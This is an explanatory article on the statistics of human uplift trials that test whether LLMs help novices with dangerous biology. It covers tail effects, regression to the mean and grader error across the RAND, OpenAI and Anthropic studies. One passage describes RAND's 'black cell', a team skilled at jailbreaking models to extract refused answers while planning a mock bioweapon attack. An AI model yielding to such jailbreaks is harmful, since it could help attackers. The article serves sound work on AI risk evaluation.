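# Do standout participants in AI biology studies reveal a hidden risk? The statistical objections and the replies

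## What does it mean to say that an average hides a few people whom AI helps a great deal?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many written questions about biology better than specialists do, but this doesn't establish whether they help an untrained or half-trained person do dangerous biology. Since 2024, several research groups have run experiments with people to find out. They usually run an uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to do a task with or without AI and then compares the results. Each group is called an arm. In biology trials, one arm typically has an LLM and the internet, and the other arm, the control, has only the internet.

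Uplift means how much better people do a task with AI than comparable people do without it, though not all writers use the word this way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines capability uplift as an AI system's ability to carry out complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts "real uplift" only when the AI raises a beginner's practical skill to the point of competence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the word implies improvement, although an experiment can also find that AI made people perform worse or changed nothing.

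Random assignment lets researchers infer cause from the comparison. People who choose to use an LLM may be more motivated, or better at research, than people who do not, and they might do better for that reason alone. Assigning people at random balances prior skill and motivation across the two groups, apart from chance, so a difference too large to be chance points to the AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the result of such a trial combines what the model can do with how well the participants manage to use it.

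The average benefit from AI has often been small or statistically uncertain. One exception is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which found that novices did much better on computer-based tasks with LLMs. In the physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict that trial's results. According to METR, the outcome surprised most of them, and several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

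That is the step some readers resist. They can accept the average as a fair measurement and still deny that it bears much on the danger. (The measurement has its own critics: Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, trace part of the small difference to wrong advice from mid-2025 models.)

### Why a few successes could matter more than the mean

The objection to relying on the average is that harm comes from the rare attempt that works from beginning to end. Plans for a weapon that are only half right harm nobody, however many there are. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, made this point in his reply to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reported a trial of GPT-4. He worried about what happens "if even one malicious expert gets over the hump".

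Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a difficult design task without AI and one succeeds. With AI, two more succeed, each moving from a score of 2 out of 10 to a 10, while the other 998 score the same as before. The number of successes has tripled, but the average score has risen by only 0.016 points, too little for any affordable trial to detect. Anyone who cares about successes should therefore look at the highest scores, the tail of the distribution, because they can learn very little about it from a report of "no significant difference in means."

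Under OpenAI's marking scheme, equal gains in score may not matter equally. A participant who missed an early step earned no credit for more advanced steps of the same kind, because failure at the early step would prevent everything after it. OpenAI also held that, in principle, only a score of 10 out of 10 for accuracy indicates that a step would succeed. A rise from 8 to 10 may therefore matter a great deal, while a rise from 3 to 5 may make no practical difference.

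The argument also draws support from differences in how much people get out of an LLM. In the laboratory trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), and Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. The average for that arm therefore combines people who worked closely with the model and people who barely used it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a more skilful user could get much more from the same system.

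Volunteers in a trial also have less time and help than a determined attacker would. OpenAI's participants worked alone, in sessions of at most five hours. Marcus objects that a real group could pool its efforts, take its time and learn from its mistakes, so it is not very reassuring that few participants reach a threshold in an afternoon.

The argument seems right about what to measure, but it does not show that AI has made rare successes more common. Some people using a tool more than others does not prove that they benefit more from it. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how heavily people used the LLMs and whether they succeeded at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. It is also awkward to cite standouts from small trials, meaning participants or teams whose results are far above the rest of their arm. If AI turned only two people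 in a thousand into successes, an arm of 77 people would usually include no one helped in this way. When a standout does appear in so small a group, either the effect is much more common than the argument supposes or the person would have done well anyway.

### Three claims about the same scores

Here is an invented trial with ten people in each arm and a score out of 100.

| Arm | Scores, lowest to highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Scores of 80 or more |
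|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-only | 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 40, 45, 50, 55 | 37 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| AI | 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 40, 45, 50, 95 | 41 | 21 | 1 of 10 |

Scores in the two arms match except at the top, where one participant in the AI arm, call her Ana, scored 95. Saying that the average gap of 4 points hides one person whom AI helped enormously combines three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

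Claim (a), that Ana succeeded because of AI, depends on how her 95 compares with the score she would have got on the same task, on the same day, with the internet alone. Nobody observed that score. Perhaps it would have been 50, or perhaps she is a gifted researcher who would have scored 95 anyway and was assigned to the AI arm by chance. The best score in the internet-only arm is no substitute, because it belongs to someone else. The table lists people in order of score, and people who share a rank are not pairs. Support for claim (a) has to come from outside the table, such as from Ana's record on similar tasks or from a log showing that the model supplied a step she had already failed to find.

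Claim (b) is that some people are responders, meaning people whose own result is much better with AI than it would have been without it. This claim is about a population, so it can be true even if nobody can identify a single responder. But like the claim about Ana, it depends on comparing each person's results with and without AI, and a trial observes only one of the two. The scores above fit three possibilities equally well, and no calculation on the two lists can distinguish them. AI may have changed nobody's result, with Ana scoring 95 either way. It may have raised Ana's score from 55 to 95 and left the other nine unchanged. Or it may have raised some of those nine scores and lowered others by the same amount, so that large individual effects cancelled out.

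Having the same people work with and without AI helps to a limited extent. Ten of the 57 novices whom Zhang and colleagues recruited alternated between working with LLMs and without them. But they switched from one task to the next, so a person's better score with AI may partly reflect easier questions.

Claim (c) is that the AI arm has more very high performers than the control arm. Researchers can test this without the unseen results. They choose a threshold, say 80, and compare how many people in each arm score above it. Because people were assigned to the arms at random, the internet-only arm shows roughly how many people in the AI arm would have passed 80 without AI. If the AI arm has more people above 80 than chance can plausibly explain, that is evidence that AI raised the rate of very high performance. This doesn't require identifying any responder, and Ana could be one of those who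 would have passed anyway.

Of the three claims, claim (c), the comparison of counts, is the closest to what matters for someone deciding how worried to be, and a randomised trial can test it directly. OpenAI made such a comparison when it counted the participants in each arm who scored at least 8 out of 10. In the invented trial, the only support for claim (c) is the bare count. Just one of the twenty people scored high, and if AI made no difference, that person had an even chance of being in the AI arm.

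The claims also don't imply one another in the ways people tend to assume. If responders exist but all climb from 10 to 50, claim (b) holds and the number of people scoring above 80 doesn't change. A real excess above 80 does mean that AI raised someone's score past 80, but that person might have scored 79 without it. On a bell-shaped distribution, moving everyone up by a fifth of a standard deviation nearly doubles the share of people who score more than three standard deviations above the old average, even though nobody gains much and the average hides no special group. Tail uplift is the stronger idea that AI raises the rate of very high performance by more than the average effect suggests. To show it, researchers need both an excess of high scorers and a reason to think that a small general improvement would not have produced that excess.

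### The statistical terms, on the same twenty people

Ana's score raises both the AI arm's mean (the sum of the scores divided by the number of people) and its standard deviation (how widely the scores scatter around the mean). She accounts for the whole 4-point gap between the arms. The AI arm's standard deviation is 21, but it would have been 11 if she had scored 55. Researchers judge a gap in means against the scatter within the arms, so a standout who creates a gap also makes it harder to tell from chance.

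The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference. For the invented trial, a standard test of the two means gives a p-value of about 0.60, so if AI had no effect, about six trials in ten would still show a gap of 4 points or more in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter limit of 0.005 for new claims about cause. People often misread a high p-value as the probability that AI is useless.

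A confidence interval is usually more informative, because it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the gap in means here, the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +20 points. (If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true gap.) So the twenty scores are compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large boost from AI. In a real trial, by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks with LLMs and 5 of 76 without. The ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

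Researchers make a false positive error when they conclude that AI has an effect and it has none. With the 0.05 convention, this happens in about 5% of trials of a useless AI, and more often if they test many outcomes and report whichever one passes. They make a false negative error when they miss an effect that exists. A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With ten people per arm and scores as scattered as these, a true average gain of 4 points would reach significance in only about 8 trials out of 100. Raising that to 80 in 100 would require nearly 300 people per arm.

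### The main studies

Four studies supply much of the human evidence in the dispute, and their differences affect how much we can conclude from a single high score. The two laboratory studies test whether people can carry out physical work, while the other two test knowledge, reasoning and planning. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) draws this contrast between the two trials of February 2026. The last column matters because human markers can vary in strictness, unlike a machine reading or a fixed answer key.

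| Study | Year | Participants | Who took part | How researchers scored the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 100 | 50 biology PhDs with laboratory experience, 50 students | Expert human graders, who did not know which arm an answer came from |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 2025 | 10 | Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience | Instrument reading for the final result |
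| Hong and colleagues | 2026 | 153 | Novices, mostly undergraduates | Mostly instruments |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 57 | Novices in biology: 47 with science or engineering backgrounds, 10 from other fields | Mostly fixed answer keys |

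## Could the best performers in the AI group have done as well without AI?

Every group has a best performer, even if the AI doesn't help, and that person tends to score further above the average in a larger group. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 25 people will on average score about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 77, the size of Hong and colleagues' AI arm, will on average score about 2.4 above it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates this distance for a group of any size n as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm.

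These are averages, and the top score is often higher. Among 77 people, there is a 38% chance that at least one scores more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a 10% chance that at least one scores more than 3. Fewer than one person in a hundred scores above 2.5, so a participant at that level looks remarkable in isolation, but a score that high is not unusual for the best of 77.

The top scorer is also quite likely to have used AI, even if the tool is useless. With groups of equal size, the chance is one half. Across four such trials, there is a 94% chance that an AI user comes first in at least one. A reader who remembers only that trial may take it as evidence that the tool helps.

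Ana, the standout in the invented trial above, is harder to explain this way. Her score of 95 is about 5 standard deviations above the internet-only arm's mean, whereas the best of ten people should be about 1.5 above it. She is only 2.6 above the mean of her own arm, because her score inflates that arm's standard deviation. In a group of ten, no score can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the group's own mean. So Ana is probably not just the luckiest of ten people whose scores follow a bell curve. But real scores may not follow one. Under a marking scheme like OpenAI's, where missing an early step loses credit for later ones, a participant who gets past that step can collect many points at once, with or without AI.

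### Regression to the mean

If the researchers gave the top scorer a second, equivalent task under the same conditions, she would probably do worse. A short derivation gives the size of the expected drop.

Treat each score as the sum of two parts, the person's lasting level and noise. Noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the level. It includes a lucky guess, a good night's sleep, a search that happened to turn up the right page, and grader variance. On the second task the level stays the same and the noise is new. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from differences in level. Since a person's two scores have only the level in common, the covariance between first and second scores equals the variance of the levels. The best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first has a slope equal to that covariance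 divided by the variance of the first scores, and this ratio is the reliability. So:

expected retest = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

If the levels and the noise both follow bell curves, this gives the exact average for people with a given first score. Otherwise it gives the best straight-line prediction.

In a trial with a mean of 5, a top score of 9 and a reliability of 0.5, the top scorer's expected retest score would be 5 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 7, so half of her 4-point lead over the mean should disappear. If the standard deviation is 2, she was about as far above the mean as the best of 25 people usually is, and she has only about a one-in-eight chance of scoring 9 or more again. Her score should fall because far more people have a lasting level of 7 than of 9, so a score of 9 comes more often from someone at level 7 having a good day than from someone at level 9 having an ordinary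 one.

Educational testers have long used the same formula to estimate what an examinee really knows. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, write it as (1 − reliability) × mean + reliability × score and credit it to Kelley in 1947. Wainer (2000) explains that the best estimate is the group mean when a test is completely unreliable and the examinee's own score when it is perfectly reliable. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Francis Galton described regression to the mean over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than themselves.

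*Regression to the mean* (2005), an epidemiology paper, adds that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only people selected on a first measurement. Picking out the standouts from a trial's results is that kind of selection.

### A repeatable score may still owe nothing to AI

Suppose the top scorer comes back, uses AI again and scores another 9. Luck now looks like a poor explanation, but this doesn't show that AI made the difference, because her usual score with AI depends on both what she can do alone and what the AI adds. A gifted student who would score 9 with a search engine and a novice who would score 4 with one could both score 9 consistently with a chatbot. High reliability would show that the standouts really do perform well with AI, but not why.

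The researchers also cannot settle the matter by retesting her without AI to see whether her score falls. In the worked case, they should expect it to fall from 9 to 7 even if the AI contributed nothing, because they chose her for a score that was probably lucky. A reader could wrongly attribute those 2 points to the AI. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns of this error in medicine, where people can easily mistake regression for a programme's effect if they have no equivalent comparison group. Retesting standouts can still be useful, but only in a design that allows for the expected drop.

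A fall on retest does not prove that the AI did nothing. If the top scorer uses AI both times and drops from 9 to 7, she is still 2 points above average. Those 2 points could come from her own ability, the AI, or both. The formula gives a reason to discount a standout's lead, but it cannot show how much of the remaining lead is due to the AI.

### The black cell in RAND's 2024 study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, in which one team's result raises all of these questions. In the study, 45 researchers played the part of attackers and wrote plans on paper. They worked in 15 teams of three, which the report calls cells. Twelve were "red cells", for which the suggested mix was one strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with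 experience of LLMs. In each of four scenarios, one red cell had only the internet, one also had a model identified as LLM A, and one also had LLM B. The models dated from summer 2023. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours.

Four biology experts and four security experts then graded the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, met to debate their differences, and then gave final scores. The main outcome, viability, is the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a plan that is strong on one but unworkable on the other scores low. The red cells scored as follows.

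| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight red cells with an LLM averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 average of the four without one. Mouton and colleagues reported no significant difference (p = 0.64).

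Three more cells worked on scenario 3, all with an LLM. Two "crimson cells", whose members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The members of the third, the "black cell", were highly experienced with LLMs and skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. They had no biological or operational background. Mouton and colleagues added this cell partway through the study, after seeing the red cells struggle to get useful answers. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells.

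This looks like the pattern we would expect if the argument about hidden standouts were right. The average shows no effect from AI, but the one team that really knew how to use the model scored highest. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the black cell scored almost twice as high as the corresponding red cells.

Compared with all 15 cells, though, 5.24 is an ordinary top score. It is 1.76 standard deviations above their mean, and the highest of 15 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 above. Eleven of the 15 cells had an LLM, so if the models made no difference, the top-scoring cell would still have had an LLM 73% of the time.

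The black cell also had an easier grading process. It started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that was associated with an average drop of more than 0.50 points in the other plans' scores. Subtracting half a point from the black cell's score leaves 4.74, below the 5.11 that the LLM A red cell received in scenario 2.

That comparison is a little unfair to the black cell, since the graders thought scenario 2 was the easiest on the biological side. Within scenario 3, a corrected 4.74 would still be more than a point above the next best plan, so there may well be something to explain. But the plan was hardly a breakthrough, since a 5 on the study's scale means a plan with several modest flaws. None of the 15 plans reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

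### How far to trust the explanation

Mouton and colleagues do offer an explanation, and it gives the LLM no credit. After studying the chat logs and talking to the team, they concluded that skill at jailbreaking had not influenced the result. They put the biological score down mainly to "diligent reading and adept interpretation" of the academic literature. On the operational side, they found that the team had not relied on the LLM for the information behind its central tactics. (Walsh describes the literature in question as being about the models, but the report is referring to biology papers.)

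Diligent reading is also a post hoc explanation for the black cell's score. The authors looked for a cause after they knew which team had won, and such a search nearly always finds one. On operational feasibility alone, the LLM A red cells averaged 3.94 against 3.06 for the internet-only cells, a lead the authors suggest might be random variation. They could have said the same of the black cell's lead. If its score was partly luck, then diligent reading gets too much credit for it, as expert use of AI would.

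It still deserves more weight than a guess, because it rests partly on records made during the work. If the main ideas in a plan never appear in the model's answers, the model probably didn't supply them. Logs are much less informative about indirect help. A chatbot might have suggested what to look up, or saved hours that the team then spent reading papers. One of the LLM A cells said its model "just saves time". No log can show whether the same three people would have scored 5.24 with the internet alone.

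The team's own account is even weaker evidence, because other teams' impressions matched their scores poorly. The LLM B cell in scenario 1 said it was getting the information it needed from the model, but it received the lowest score of any red cell. The top-scoring red cell, which used LLM A in scenario 2, believed it had more success using the internet. People may misjudge how a tool affected their result even if they are right about which tool felt useful.

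Mouton and colleagues also conclude from the black cell's success and the crimson cells' failure that who is on a team seems to matter more than whether it has an LLM. Walsh agrees that this is probably true. It is plausible because the members differed in what they knew about biotechnology and in how much other work they had. But the comparison includes only three cells, and each wrote one plan. With one score per team, nobody can separate a lasting difference between teams from noise, so the study gives no estimate of the reliability in the formula above. The black cell's expected score on an equivalent task would be about 4.8 if the reliability were 0.8, but only about 3.7, not far above the average, if it were 0.2.

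The logs are evidence against the idea that the black cell got its plan from the model, but they are not enough to show that careful reading produced the high score or that the LLM contributed nothing to it. The claim that the black cell is a case of hidden uplift has even less support, because there was no control team for comparison and the logs, the only direct evidence of how the team worked, count against it.

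### Why luck alone does not favour the AI arm

These points weaken claim (a), that a particular standout succeeded because of AI, much more than claim (c), that the AI arm contains more very high performers than the control arm. Random assignment balances luck as well as ability between the arms, and people in the internet-only arm also have good days. If AI had no effect, luck would push about the same share of each arm over any threshold.

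Medical researchers rely on the same reasoning. Patients tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. In *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, Kypri (2020) calls controlling for this improvement the principal reason to assign patients at random to treatment or a control group. Both groups move back towards their usual state, so this change cancels out when researchers compare them.

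AI could raise the rate of high scores even if nobody can reliably repeat one. Suppose each group has 100 equally able people, and each person has a 5% chance of a top mark without AI and a 15% chance with it. The researchers should expect about 5 top marks in the control group and 15 in the AI group. If they retest those 15 people with AI, they should expect only about two to succeed again. A sceptic could fairly say that the top scorers were lucky, but AI would still have tripled the number of top marks. That increase matters to anyone worried about rare successful attempts, because a success is just as bad whether it came from luck or skill.

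The reply depends on the trial's size and how it is run. Luck affects the two arms equally only on average, and in a small trial the number of lucky high performers can easily differ by one or two. The researchers also have to treat and grade both arms alike, or the noise will differ between them.

RAND's red cells come close to meeting the second condition, and high scores were no more common among the cells with an LLM. One of the four internet-only cells scored 4 or more, as did two of the eight with an LLM. With so few cells, the study could have missed a large effect, and Mouton and colleagues say that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

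It would be unfair to strengthen that count by adding the black cell to the LLM side. The report describes all 15 cells as randomly assigned, but the authors created this one midway through to see what skilled users could get out of a model. They had no comparison team of similar people who used only the internet, worked to the same late schedule and were marked by the same four experts.

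## How much of a top score comes from the grader?

When an expert gives a written plan 9 out of 10, part of that 9 depends on which expert marked it. We can write the score as an average plus four parts:

score = average + quality + leniency + disagreement + residual error

Quality is how far above or below average the plan would score if a very large pool of qualified graders marked it. Leniency is how generous this grader is to every plan (severity is leniency with the sign reversed). Disagreement is this grader's particular reaction to this plan. Two equally strict experts can rank two plans in opposite orders, perhaps because one of them knows the laboratory steps well enough to notice a mistake. Residual error is the part of the mark that would change if the same grader marked the same plan on another day. Researchers can separate it from disagreement only if graders mark some plans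 twice without remembering their first mark.

In this section, reliability, written r, means the share of variance in one grader's scores that comes from real differences between the plans. Those differences include the effects of luck. In the retest formula above, a participant's lucky search counted as noise because it would not repeat, but here, if it led to a better plan, the plan's higher quality is a real difference.

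Suppose scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the variance is 4. Suppose also that each plan has a different grader, and that quality accounts for 2 of that 4, leniency for 0.5, disagreement for 1 and residual error for 0.5. The reliability is then 2/4, or 0.5. If all the parts follow bell curves, a plan's lead over the mean divides, on average, in the same proportions as the variance. A plan that scores 9 is 4 points above the mean. On average, 2 of those points come from quality, 0.5 from a lenient grader, 1 from a grader who happened to like this plan, and 0.5 from residual error.

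The plan with the highest score was probably good and probably also marked generously, even if every grader was careful. If 25 plans were equally good, grading with this much error would still put the top one about 2.8 points above the mean on average.

Some of the error disappears if one grader marks every plan, since a lenient grader then raises all the scores equally. In the example, reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.57. That error returns when plans are graded under different procedures, as happened with RAND's black cell, which was graded late and without discussion.

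### What extra graders can fix

Averaging several graders reduces the error and leaves the quality alone. If k graders mark each plan independently, the variance due to error falls to 1/k of its former size. Dividing the quality variance by the new total gives the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, two graders give 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, and four give 2 / 2.5 = 0.80.

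| Reliability of one grader | Two graders | Four graders | Eight graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the example above, with one grader per plan, the top-scoring plan of 25 would score about 8.9 on average, and its expected quality would be about 7.0. With four graders per plan, the top score drops to about 8.1, but the winning plan's expected quality rises to about 7.5. Standouts in a carefully graded trial will therefore tend to have lower scores but be better plans.

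The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If graders discuss a plan before giving their final marks, one persuasive colleague can move them all, so they may agree more closely without being more accurate. A more serious problem is that the formula measures error only by how much graders disagree. If all four overrate confident writing, the formula will include that shared error in its estimate of the plan's quality.

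### Longer answers and recognisable prose

Zhang and colleagues found that free-text responses from the AI arm of their trial were about 38 words longer on average (95% interval 24 to 51). Step-by-step lists were more common by 22 percentage points, and connecting words such as "therefore" were slightly more frequent. They concluded that the responses often contained text written by the model, as well as reasoning informed by it.

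A long, well-organised plan can earn marks it doesn't deserve, because it has more chances to mention each item on a marking scheme and an assessor may mistake fluency for competence. (If the extra material is correct and useful, the marks are deserved.) The risk is probably greater when the assessor lacks the expertise the plan appears to show. In one exercise in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), experts who probed the model reported that it helped most where they knew least, though one cautioned that this impression might arise partly because errors are hard to recognise outside one's own field. An LLM grader may not help, since Zhang and colleagues cite research which found that GPT-4's judgements favour longer answers more than people's do.

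Style may not favour the AI arm. Zhang and colleagues also found that its responses were about a tenth of a standard deviation less clear, and an impatient expert might mark down a padded answer.

Even a small grading bonus can matter for the highest scores. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, about 6.7% of plans score above 8. If graders give every plan in the AI arm an undeserved half point, that share rises to 10.6%. If instead only a quarter of the participants in the arm hand in polished model text, and graders give each of their plans an undeserved 2 points, the average still rises by half a point, but 12.7% of plans score above 8. This looks like tail uplift because high scores increase by more than a general half-point improvement would explain, even though AI has not improved any of the plans.

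The usual protection against favouritism is blinding, which means not telling graders which arm of the study an answer came from. OpenAI used it in its 2024 trial. But a grader who has read a lot of chatbot output may still recognise its lists and connecting words. They might then score the answer more generously if they expect AI to help, or more harshly if they expect it to invent facts.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis of participants' notes shows how easily blinding can fail. They had LLMs label the notes for qualities such as confidence and frustration without telling the LLMs which arm each participant was in. But in the published sample notes, people in the AI arm write openly about what they asked the model, and people in the control arm say how much an LLM would have helped. This makes the labels less convincing but does not affect the accuracy scores.

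Researchers could ask graders to guess which study arm each answer came from, and report how often the graders were right. They could also put all the answers into one plain format before marking. Neither step would remove a bias towards longer answers, but having graders check whether specific facts are present and correct should reduce it.

### Anthropic's graded trials

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports its trials in system cards, the testing documents it publishes with new models. Its 2025 trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 asked novices for plans to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to the stricter safety designation of Claude Opus 4. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants, for example.

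Later trials used people with more training. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists without a weapons background to write a complete virology protocol in up to 16 hours. The marking scheme had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each for a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also included results from an earlier trial in which ten people used Claude Opus 4.5 and eleven were controls.

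Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic calls the Mythos Preview protocols significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but its written account doesn't include confidence intervals, the number of graders or how closely they agreed. Anthropic warns that conditions differed, since the Opus 4.5 groups could spread their hours over four days and the later groups over three. That may be why people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, although in groups of ten the difference could easily be due to chance.

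Some accounts of this trial quote average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but neither number appears in the card's written description. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, gives scores from the chart of results that range from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working without a person. The results include two control groups, so 0.37 might belong to the other one, but this is unconfirmed.

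The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6, even though the average improved by more than two failures between those models. An effect hidden in the tail would instead improve the best results with little change in the average.

Chance can account for much of this. Suppose everyone in a group is equally skilled and failing one gate doesn't affect the chance of failing another. Among twelve people averaging 4.3 failures, at least one would have two or fewer about 88% of the time. Among ten people averaging 6.6, that would happen about 16% of the time. The person who used the older model is therefore more likely to be a real standout, but may just have been a better virologist than the others.

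Lenient grading could also contribute to a top score. If a grader overlooks a tenth of the real failures, a protocol with three of them has a 27% chance of being recorded as having two or fewer. Selecting the lowest count therefore tends to pick out protocols on which a grader missed something. Even a protocol with two critical failures would not work, and nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol.

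### When one plan is enough to raise the alarm

Anthropic ran another trial with Mythos Preview that focused on the single best plan. Ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours with the model to construct a catastrophic scenario, and several outside experts graded each report independently. Anthropic would have considered the capability notable if the graders had judged even one plan both substantially uplifted and credibly executable, and if the results had also differed clearly from those with earlier models. No plan met that standard. The graders found technical gaps in even the highest-rated plans and judged the overall results consistent with those from earlier models.

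This rule reflects the idea that one success may matter more than the average, but its results depend heavily on the graders. If a grader wrongly approves an unworkable plan 5% of the time, one grader reviewing ten unworkable plans has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Requiring two independent graders to agree cuts that chance to about 2.5%, but it also makes a real danger easier to miss. If each grader would recognise a workable plan 80% of the time, both would recognise it only 64% of the time.

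Asking experts whether a plan was "uplifted" raises a further problem, because all ten participants had the model and the graders had to imagine what each would have written without it.

The same difficulty affects the newest card with human results, which is for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic announced the model in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 worked on one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

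A specialist probably has a fair idea of how long a literature search takes, so these opinions are some evidence, but much weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide. The passages Mowshowitz quotes give no range around the 15 days, so it is hard to know how much of the increase comes from a change in the model and how much from different graders.

A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the highest-rated report. This could mean that experts get the most out of the model, or write the best reports with or without it. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgement that the model falls short of its higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that it is unclear what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method would detect when someone works out how to overcome the models' weaknesses.

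### A large effect without much grading

Generous grading is unlikely to explain all the apparent benefits of AI. The benefits also appeared in the online trial by Zhang and colleagues, where most of the tasks had fixed answers and so left graders little discretion.

The trial covered eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47, who could program, each worked in one condition and usually did one long task. People in the AI condition could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare the models' answers.

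Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them, so novices with LLMs were right about three and a half times as often. On questions about practical work with human pathogens, the mean score was 0.104 without LLMs and 0.413 with them.

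The exception was a long virology task, which they scored with a rubric (a list of criteria for awarding marks). Fifteen people each spent up to 13 hours on it. The control arm averaged 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI arm did better on one of the six parts and the control arm on three.

If the rubric had rewarded AI prose, we would expect the AI arm to have gained an advantage here. The result is weak evidence against a large style bonus in this trial. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the arms scored about the same because everyone received the key scientific paper, which left less for an LLM to find. AI may also have made the answers worse, with generous marking making up part of the loss.

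The instructions given to participants left out a section that accounted for three of the ten rubric criteria in the final part, so the researchers scored people on the other seven. Since this applied to both arms, it should not have favoured either, but it makes comparisons with models working alone less fair.

The trial provides less evidence about standouts than its large average effect suggests. Zhang and colleagues give no statistic for agreement between graders on the long task. They show the spread of individual scores only in charts. Their main summary chart adds the mean for the top half of performers in each group, but that category is too broad to show whether a few people scored far above the rest. Even with an answer key, some luck remains in the scores, because most questions went to only one or two people and some questions were easier than others.

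The trial establishes that AI can produce a large gain in accuracy that lenient grading can't explain, but not that the best plan in another trial got its score because of AI.

### How grading error can hide tail uplift

So far grading error has been a reason to distrust standouts. But people who worry about rare successes can reasonably reply that random error affects both arms and usually makes a real difference between them look smaller.

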